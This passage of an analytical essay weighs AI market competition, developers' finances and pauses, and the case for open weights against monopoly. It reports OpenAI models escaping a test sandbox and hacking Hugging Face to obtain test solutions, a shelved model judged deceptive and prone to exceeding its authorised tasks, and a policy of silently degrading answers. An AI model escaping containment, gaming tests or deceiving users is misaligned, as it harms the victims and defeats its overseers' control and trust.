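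Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reaches a similar conclusion from the finding that open models that run on a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less. A firm can hardly keep a market advantage unless it constantly improves its models or offers something else, such as better connections to customers' software. The profit from a short lead can therefore explain why firms keep racing, but it is no reason to think that one model will end the race.

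### Scale and market concentration

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Foundation models are large general models that companies adapt to many uses. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023), the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable ones tends toward natural monopoly. Developing such a model costs a great deal, but serving another customer costs little. If development costs $4 billion, a single firm with 100 million customers has to recover $40 from each. If two firms each develop a model and split those customers evenly, each firm has to recover $80 per customer.

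In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition among the leading developers but worried about two ways it could end. The market could tip towards one firm as its size brings it further advantages. Firms could also combine stages of production, extending their power over chips or cloud computing to models, or their dominance in models to the businesses that depend on them. In an earlier paper, they wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to newcomers and stop a monopoly in models from spreading to the products built on them.

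Data centres add to these fixed costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the data centre lasts six years, its owner spends about seven-eighths of the total before serving any customers, so each answer costs nearly twice as much at half capacity as at full capacity.

The market has not tipped toward a single firm so far. High fixed costs limit the number of firms that can compete at the frontier, but several can survive if demand is large enough to cover all their costs. In 2026 there is more evidence for the worry about firms that control several stages of production. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and sells its own models, while Anthropic rents computing power from Google and Amazon, both of which also sell competing models.

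### Customers, staff and capital

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at 6 to 12 months but argues that the difficulty of changing supplier lasts longer. It gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a 54 percent share of coding business among large companies. Many of these companies have built the agent into the systems they use to test and release software, so replacing it would mean changing those systems as well as choosing another model.

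MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use rather than from subscriptions. These customers can move some of their work to other providers whenever they like. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers only in April 2026, according to a count cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and it could lose them quickly. One critic of Anthropic's prices told Axios that some open models were "as good without the price tag".

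Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, even though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the company struggled against OpenAI in that period. Loyal customers could explain the growth, but so could a market growing fast enough to raise every strong competitor's revenue. Programming tools probably do lock customers in, but there is little sign that this could protect a leader for years. Coding agents may even make switching easier by doing much of the work.

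A lead also helps a firm raise money, which a start-up may need to survive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that investors had valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. Such valuations assume rapid growth. A start-up that falls behind can lose its backers and have to close or sell itself to more aggressive owners. Trout thinks this risk influences managers more than the risk of a rare catastrophe does.

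OpenAI was under some of this pressure in August 2026, when it said that quarterly sales growth had slowed to 18 percent. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war with Chinese competitors. In the second quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Anthropic was far better off financially. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own data centres.

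Money and success also attract staff. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee at $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any of the large public technology companies. Firms with this much revenue per employee can pay gifted researchers very large sums, and shares in a company that seems to be winning make the offer more attractive.

### Anthropic's accounts

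Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives the most detailed public account of what a leading developer earns and risks.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
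| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic mainly blames the loss on computing power that it bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. The expenses also include about $2 billion for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations, which required no cash that quarter. Without that expense, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss is an accounting charge, which arose because the recorded value of notes it had issued that convert into shares went up.

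Anthropic's spending commitments matter more than its quarterly loss. It has promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue and six times the $147 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside this total.

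Whether Anthropic has promised too much depends on how fast it grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year, and finds that this spending grows fourfold annually. If spending stayed at $40 billion a year, the $895 billion would last 22 years. If it kept growing fourfold a year, Anthropic would use up the $895 billion in two and a half years and would by then be spending about $1.3 trillion a year. The company will probably end up somewhere in between, but even then it needs several times its present revenue. Sacra, an investment research company, estimates that annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, which is fast but well short of a fourfold annual rate.

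Contracts like these protect a firm from shortages and may lower its costs. They also make slowing down more expensive, because a developer that must pay for data centres whether or not it uses them loses more from a pause than one that rents by the month. Google's purchase commitments were even larger, at $924 billion, though it has other businesses to help pay for them. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to *Anthropic on track to turn a profit faster than rival OpenAI*.

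### AI that speeds up the firm's own research

A developer can profit from its best model without selling it, by using it to develop the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. In a possible later stage, called "closing the loop", agents would build and train new models themselves. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing to mean that closing the loop is the core of its business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

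This motive is close to premise 3, that a lead grows once AI does AI research, but a firm can automate its research without believing that premise. If all the leading companies speed up together, as the rankings of autumn 2026 suggest, each needs automation just to keep its place.

### The fear of investing too little

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He gave an ordinary business reason: Google could use any surplus data centres for its other services. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate for Meta, but that he saw a higher risk in being too slow if superintelligence came early. Two months later Altman wrote that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that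 a shortage would hurt it more than a surplus.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft was more sceptical. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the industry to overbuild and looked forward to renting computing power once prices fell. He also dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as benchmark hacking.

The firms show little sign of reconsidering their spending. Google expects to invest significantly more in 2027, and Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 forecast in October. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply, so the surplus that Nadella expected had not appeared. Altman now talks about pacing development, but he still defends buying huge amounts of computing power.

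Executives may act on a fear of exclusion even if they think it is unlikely. Suppose a firm is considering data centres that will make a profit of $30 billion if demand for AI is strong and lose $20 billion if it is weak. The firm should build them if strong demand is at least 40 percent likely. Now suppose the firm would lose $300 billion of its existing business if demand were strong and it had not built them. Then it should build them even if strong demand is only about 6 percent likely. This reasoning can be sound, as with Google's worries about its search business, but it is open to abuse because a large enough imagined loss will justify almost any project.

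Winner-take-all arguments are less prominent when executives speak to shareholders. Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence on quarterly calls, found no mentions by Amazon or Google in October. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, instead called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and predicted that the company's cloud division could have a trillion dollars of annual revenue within five to ten years. The division can reach that figure even if Amazon never builds the leading model.

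### Who gains when models are cheap

Firms that sell chips or cloud computing often want models to be cheap, because customers buy models and computing power together. A company with $100 for an AI project has $40 left for computing power if the model costs $60, but it can spend the full $100 if the model is free. Economists call such products complements, and a firm usually profits when competition drives down the price of a complement to its own product.

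Nvidia is the clearest case, since it can sell chips to whichever developer is ahead and to everyone trying to catch up. Roytburg reports that Nvidia had record revenue of $96 billion in one quarter and expected $108 billion in the next. Nvidia would do better with hundreds of AI developers, which open weights help to create, than with one dominant developer, because a single large customer could demand lower prices or design its own chips.

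OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models, so a free model of similar quality costs them revenue. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw such a model, update its safeguards or stop people from misusing it. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspects that rules based on these concerns would entrench the largest companies.

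Commercial interest doesn't always predict a company's position. Google and OpenAI signed Nvidia's July 2026 letter against restricting open weights, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. OpenAI has an open-weight model and wants national rules rather than a ban. It gave up little by signing as long as it kept its best models closed. Amodei called less capable open models "a public good", so Anthropic and the signatories disagree less than the headlines suggest.

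Other large firms have a financial interest in both open and closed models. Microsoft earns money when customers run open models on its cloud, but it also owns part of OpenAI. Google sells cloud computing, chips and its own closed models, so a cheap open model takes some revenue from its closed models and brings in some from cloud computing and chips.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and for several years it gave its models away. It offered the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within days. That July it released Llama 2, free for most commercial uses. Zuckerberg explained why a year later in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued that openness would not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not sell access to its models. He also wanted to avoid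 depending on a competitor's closed system, because Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build.

Meta changed direction after Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. It invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, hired the company's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory, and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta released the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights.

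Zuckerberg cited safety, and a more capable model does carry more risk, but Meta's commercial position had also changed. Giving a model away was useful when Meta mainly wanted to stop others from charging it for access or dictating terms. By October 2026, the company was telling investors that Muse was very expensive to run, that its cost-efficiency should improve more than tenfold within a year, and that it would be profitable once revenue grew. A firm that hopes to earn money from a model has less reason to let competitors run it for free. Open-source accelerationists who relied on Meta were depending on a business strategy that could change, though nobody can take back the Llama weights that people have already downloaded.

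### Promises and pauses

OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a like-minded, safety-conscious project that nears AGI first, which is the clearest promise by any leading firm to give up a race. By autumn 2026 that situation was no longer remote. OpenAI's president had spoken of an AGI era, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with a declared commitment to safety, often had the highest-ranked model. OpenAI kept competing. It alone decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and shares its values, and no outsider can enforce the clause. It would also struggle to pay for $1.4 trillion of computing power if it stopped selling competitive models.

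OpenAI has, however, paused some work for short periods. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what the company did after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

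During the September pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released no new flagship until GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Google took first place in the meantime.

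OpenAI may have withheld the model for commercial reasons. Trout argues that competition pushes firms to prevent accidents that harm customers, but that a firm gains little commercially by preventing rare catastrophes. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI had good reason to withhold it even if it cared only about sales. The September pause is harder to explain commercially because the model involved was not on sale, though OpenAI acted only after something had gone wrong.

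Trout himself thinks that developers neglect catastrophic risks. He cites hurried safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on how to control future superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to be given higher priority. He proposes compulsory insurance as a remedy, but he has an interest in it because he works for a company that insures AI. His evidence also predates the pauses of 2026.

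Some of the people closest to OpenAI's safety work don't trust the company. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had resigned by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. On 9 October it said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, while OpenAI denies firing them for raising concerns. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. Outsiders can't tell which account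 is accurate, but the firings may discourage other employees from reporting problems, whatever OpenAI intended.

Anthropic has lost staff over the same question. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Still, Anthropic has more legal freedom than most companies to give up profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance shareholders' financial interests with a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses most of the board, and the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force the company to go faster.

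This structure permits restraint but doesn't require it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would do nothing to pace itself alone except let outside evaluators work inside the company. But five weeks later Anthropic made its 14-day promise without waiting for its rivals.

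## The case for open release as a guard against monopoly

A firm can break its promise to give up a race. Open-source accelerationists want a safeguard that nobody can withdraw. Once a developer publishes a model's weights and people download them, no change of policy can return the model to a single owner. If developers publish weights often enough, rivals can always copy something close to the leader's AI, and premise 2 is false.

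The argument has four steps:

- Control of AGI by one actor is the worst of the likely outcomes.
- Open weights spread capability widely enough to prevent it.
- Many holders of powerful AI keep one another in check.
- Wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

Few supporters of open release defend all four, and they want openness for different reasons.

### The supporters

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on social media in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, who runs the start-up Extropic and at first posted anonymously as Beff Jezos. According to Know Your Meme, he described the movement that June as a reaction by engineers against would-be "gatekeepers and controllers" of AI's power. A month later, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he argued against trusting such people on more theoretical grounds, writing that a hierarchy fails if its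 leaders are corrupt or receive distorted information, whereas a market with many competitors can adapt when some of them are wrong.

The notes cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, under which a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Verdon concludes that society should preserve variety. But selection also reduces variety. If half of an economy belongs to firms that grow by 10 percent a year and half to firms that grow by 2 percent, the faster firms will own 98 percent of it after 50 years. Competition keeps many actors in business only if new ones appear or the slower ones can copy the leaders. Open release could help with both, though the notes don't mention open weights.

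The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as a supporter of the movement and AI safety as one of its chief adversaries. In *The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), his business partner Ben Horowitz makes the more practical case that open source is critical for security, innovation and competition.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, worries more about culture and politics than about AGI. In 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he urged a Senate committee to support the "rapid and free exchange" of research, code and trained models, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he thought the real disaster would be a few corporations taking control of AI, and that other scientists' warnings about AI were helping those corporations' lobbyists.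 The CFA Institute (2026) quotes him as saying that AI assistants must not be "under the proprietary control of a handful of companies", because people will increasingly get their information through them. He doesn't expect anything like Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" next year. His case for openness therefore holds even if AGI is far off, but for the same reason it offers little guidance on stopping an actor that is about to build it.

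Hugging Face hosts open models, and its business depends on openness. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told a House committee that open-source AI was "extremely aligned" with American interests (VentureBeat, *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*). Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people can't inspect, adapt or control the services they use.

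Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the fear of concentrated power but also takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. He calls his alternative d/acc, with the d standing for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" and "differential". *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues that society should speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as air filters, secure software and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from published instructions. Buterin and Verdon debated in 2026. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, from a16z crypto, summarises their disagreement as a choice between pushing AI forward as fast as possible and doing so more carefully, to avoid both concentrated power and a loss of control.

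### The letter of July 2026

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July, is the fullest recent statement of the case for open release as a guard against monopoly. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and policymakers in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

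The signatories argue that open weights create competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application makers as well as among model developers, which lowers prices and spreads the gains from AI. They also argue that a customer who runs a model on its own machines can keep its data, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one supplier.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that let its AI silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. A supplier doesn't have this kind of control over customers who already hold the model's weights.

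The signatories' third argument is that a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure". Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and too many people depend on each one. This is a good reason to use several different models, but open weights don't guarantee that people will. If a thousand companies run the same open model, their copies all have the same flaws, and nobody can update them all at once.

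The letter also admits that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose a ban. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as a normal technique and would leave unlawful copying to targeted laws and contracts.

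The letter never mentions AGI. Its arguments about competition and customer control are strong when applied to market leadership, the mildest sense of winning. A firm can accept all of them and still keep its best model closed, as Google and OpenAI do, so the long list of signatories is not evidence that the industry thinks open release would prevent a decisive advantage.

### Whether monopoly is the worst outcome

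Some people who don't call for open models also fear a monopoly on AGI. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and gain permanent military superiority. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that no party, not even a well-behaved AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He notes that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era and the terrorists of Edward Snowden's time were real, but that Americans later decided they had given up too much freedom to fight them.

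Buterin complained in 2023 of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a few people "extreme and opaque power", as quoted by Unchained. He also said that most people would rather delay advanced AI by a decade than let one group monopolise it, according to BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach*. If he is right, that preference supports slowing AI development, which open release does not do.

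Verdon is an unusual ally for people who fear losing control of their future. His notes express "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and he calls himself a post-humanist. He might count it as a success if machines replaced people but went on to spread intelligence through the universe, whereas Buterin would count that among the disasters that e/acc has no good plan to prevent.

Someone who thinks mass death is worse than dictatorship could still favour open release as a guard against monopoly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that open release lowers the chance that one actor controls AGI from 10 to 6 percent but raises the chance of a catastrophe caused by misuse from 2 to 4 percent. Open release is then worthwhile if a monopoly would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. The result depends as much on how far open release changes the two probabilities as on how bad each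 outcome would be.

### What a downloaded model gives its holder

The hardest objection to open release is that it may spread too little capability to prevent a monopoly. Publishing a model's weights shares only the abilities its developer had reached by then, and most independent estimates for 2026 put the best open models 4 to 8 months behind the best closed ones. Buterin himself thinks there is a high chance that the most powerful models will be closed.

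Running a model also takes hardware. Kimi K3 needs about 44 times the memory of a 64-gigabyte laptop. Smaller open models are easier to run. In a comment on Hugging Face's account of its July break-in, one reader claims that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers. A hospital or university could afford that, but a company with a large data centre can run many thousands of copies. If two actors have the same weights but one has a hundred times as many chips, that actor can do about a hundred times as much AI work.

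Barak contrasts this with the 1970s, when hobbyists in California saw small, cheap machines as a way to take control of computing away from companies like IBM. Personal computers fulfilled much of that hope. AI has been moving in the opposite direction, because developers improve it mainly by using more chips, data and power. Tim Scott points out on the news site Truthout that Nvidia dominates advanced AI chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. All four signed the letter. A customer who switches from a closed model to an open one may therefore still depend on these companies.

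Open release by others does the leader little harm. It can study their models, use their research and publish nothing in return. It can also stop selling access to its strongest model so that rivals can't distil it. Amodei notes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Open release elsewhere would not reveal such a model, though it would give other countries better models to respond with.

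It is also unclear who will keep paying for open models. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source software thrives on contributed labour. Volunteers can write code, but they can't supply the data centres that models need. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. The developers who give such models away usually earn money from something else, have government backing, or hope to attract customers while they trail their competitors. They may stop releasing models openly when their interests change, as Meta did.

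The supply of strong open models now depends heavily on China. In July, Xi Jinping called for "a symphony of global cooperation" in AI rather than a solo performance by one country. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, observes that this position was close to that of the American companies that published their letter a week later. If Chinese developers or their government decided that openness no longer served them, the rest of the world would keep the models it had already downloaded, but those models would protect against a monopoly only while they remained close to the frontier.

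### How short the lead has to be

How closely open models must follow the leader to prevent a monopoly depends on how fast AI improves. If a leader can dominate its rivals once its AI is ten times as capable as theirs, and open models always trail it by the same number of months, then faster improvement means that this lag must be shorter to prevent dominance. The tenfold threshold is arbitrary, but the same relationship holds for any other threshold.

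| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage if open models are 4 months behind | If they are 8 months behind | Lag at which the leader is ten times as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 40 months |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 20 months |
| 3 months | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 10 months |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times | 3.3 months |

If capability doubles every six months, open models could fall more than a year and a half behind and still prevent dominance, but if it doubles every month, even their current lags are too long. Open release is therefore most useful against a monopoly when leads are short and progress is steady, and least useful if premise 3 holds and the leader's research keeps accelerating.

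A leader's advantage in chips makes the threshold harder to meet. With a four-month lead and a six-month doubling time, a leader with ten times as many chips as its closest follower can do about 16 times as much AI work in total. Several followers together could match it, but only if they coordinated. But the lag would fall to almost nothing if the leader released its own weights. Supporters of openness would like that most, but they could only make a leader do it through the law.

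### Whether many holders keep one another in check

If open models keep pace and thousands of companies, governments and private groups have powerful AI, they can restrain one another when the danger comes from one of them being stronger than the rest. A firm can't charge monopoly prices if its customers have alternatives, and an army is less likely to attack neighbours whose weapons are as good as its own.

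Other dangers don't require one actor to be stronger than the rest. A group could release a deadly virus without having a better AI than its victims. If each of 1,000 holders of the AI independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. The other 999 may have good intentions and equally capable AI, but that helps only if they can stop the attack or limit the damage. If their defences stop 99 of every 100 such attacks, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

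Buterin's main criticism of e/acc is that when attack is easier than defence, spreading power widely may prevent a dictatorship by one particular group but leaves a constant risk of catastrophe. People may eventually accept a protector who promises to end the danger and then stays in power, so a policy meant to prevent monopoly could help create one. Buterin concludes that decentralised power is stable only when defence is easy, so he wants to build the defences at the same time as the AI.

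Scott adds that having the same weights does not give everyone equal power. Large companies and government agencies have private data, specialists and data centres, so they can adapt an open model to monitor workers or decide who gets a service. The people they monitor may be free to download the same model, but doing so gives them no say in how an employer or a police force uses its copy.

### Attack and defence

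Supporters of open release think wide access helps defenders. The letter's signatories argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses and practise responding to attacks. Many independent teams can also examine an open model and fix the flaws they find. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched an alliance of companies to promote this view. "The world needs both closed and open models," it wrote, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

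LeCun is relaxed about the dangers. At the VivaTech fair in 2026, he pointed out that email had brought spam and scams and that people had dealt with those too, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The comparison works for harms that people can survive and learn from, but not for an engineered pandemic, after which there may be no second chance to improve defences.

Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open weights. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

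His main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other countermeasures would take years to make and distribute even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. Giving defenders the same model as an attacker does not help if they need years to act on its advice and the attacker needs only weeks.

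Suppose that after getting a new model, an attacker needs three months to prepare and defenders need six weeks to repair their software. The defenders finish first even if everyone gets the model on the same day. If the defence is a vaccine that takes two years, the defenders need a head start of 21 months. Open models currently lag closed ones by about 4 to 8 months, so defenders with access to closed models have a head start of that length. That may be enough to repair software, provided that people install the updates, but it is far too short to develop a vaccine.

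The further open models trail the frontier, the more time defenders have to prepare, but the less those models do to prevent a monopoly. An open model that matched the leader on the day of its release would protect best against a monopoly but leave defenders no time. Only better defences can ease this conflict, which is a strong argument for Buterin's version of accelerationism over Verdon's.

Buterin would use liability to pay for some of those defences. He suggests holding liable not only users, developers and companies that offer AI as a service, but also the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. Every laboratory and data centre would then have a financial reason to improve its security. The proposal would work better for computers than for viruses that people can make from ordinary materials. Courts might also struggle to collect damages after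 a disaster large enough to bankrupt everyone responsible.

### The Hugging Face incident

By the time Amodei replied, a break-in at Hugging Face had given both sides a real case to argue about. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems in July and reached some internal data and passwords. The company's own AI tools helped detect the intrusion. Its staff then wanted an AI to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded actions.

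The staff first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left the company.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had caused the incident. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, after deliberately reducing their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models escaped from the test environment to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and broke in to get them. Delangue praised OpenAI's help afterwards, but in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he says that no "single company working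 in secret" will solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI.

The incident is good evidence that keeping weights closed does not make a model safe. It also shows that a defender can urgently need a model that no supplier can restrict. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test one before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

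A closed developer can meet part of this need by giving trusted defenders a version of its model that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI has a programme for this and has since admitted Hugging Face to it. But a defender must apply in advance and still send its data to another company. Small organisations may also find it harder than Hugging Face did to earn that trust.

The incident is much weaker evidence that open release helps defenders more than attackers. It was a single case, and the defender had chips and AI experts that most victims lack. GLM-5.2's abilities also favoured defence. It could analyse the records, but in official tests it was well behind the best closed models at carrying out attacks, so it would probably have struggled to mount the attack it helped investigate. An open model as capable as OpenAI's would help defenders more, but attackers could remove its safeguards and use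 it for attacks.

### Testing before release

Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The letter's signatories also favour thorough testing, but they want restrictions to follow "real and demonstrated harms". A regulator can wait for a closed model to cause such harms and then order the developer to change or withdraw it, but evidence of harm from an open model may arrive too late to act on.

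The same tests would probably be harder for open models to pass. If a model can help to make a biological weapon, a closed developer can try to block those requests and monitor its users. An open developer has to remove the ability or make it very hard to recover. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, which might make this possible. Until such methods work, some models could pass only as closed products.

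Some supporters of open models see any such rule as an attack on open source. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that a law can't deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model, whatever it can do. He is right about models that could cause a catastrophe. But the rule's threshold matters a great deal, because a low one would cover harmless models whose developers can't afford the tests.

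Amodei's other proposals might affect open models more than the tests would. He wants stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation. Neither measure restricts open release, but Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so both would probably leave open models further behind closed ones. Amodei accepts this because he fears an authoritarian monopoly more than an American one, and someone who fears both equally has less reason to agree with him.

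### The accelerationists' replies

Supporters of open release can answer that most work doesn't need the best model. The letter's signatories expect organisations to reserve frontier models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. They say that American leadership will depend on how widely AI spreads rather than on "one frontier AI model". The argument is convincing for the economy, where wide use can matter more than a small technical lead. But it doesn't address the case of a leader that needs its best model for only one purpose, such as disabling a rival's defences or speeding up its own research.

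A second reply is that followers can pool their resources. The AI Alliance, a group of more than 200 organisations, leads one such effort, Project Tapestry, with LeCun as chief science adviser. According to Luxsure, the plan is for countries, universities and companies to train open models together while each keeps control of its own data. This would let them shape a model before its release, which they can't do by downloading someone else's. But the CFA Institute notes that the partners would need a coordinator they trust, as well as cloud capacity, reliable energy and long-term investment. Pooling may make up for a shortage of data more easily than for a shortage of chips.

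Konwinski admits that even a well-funded group of open researchers could not match the largest companies' budgets, but he thinks having less money might push them towards new designs that the companies overlook. Cheap breakthroughs do happen, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. But any method the researchers publish will also help their richer competitors.

Hardware also gets cheaper. Buterin estimates that a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer does today in about five years. If so, private individuals will eventually have very powerful models whatever governments decide. But five years is a long time in a race where the lead changes within weeks, and the delay would matter even more during an intelligence explosion.

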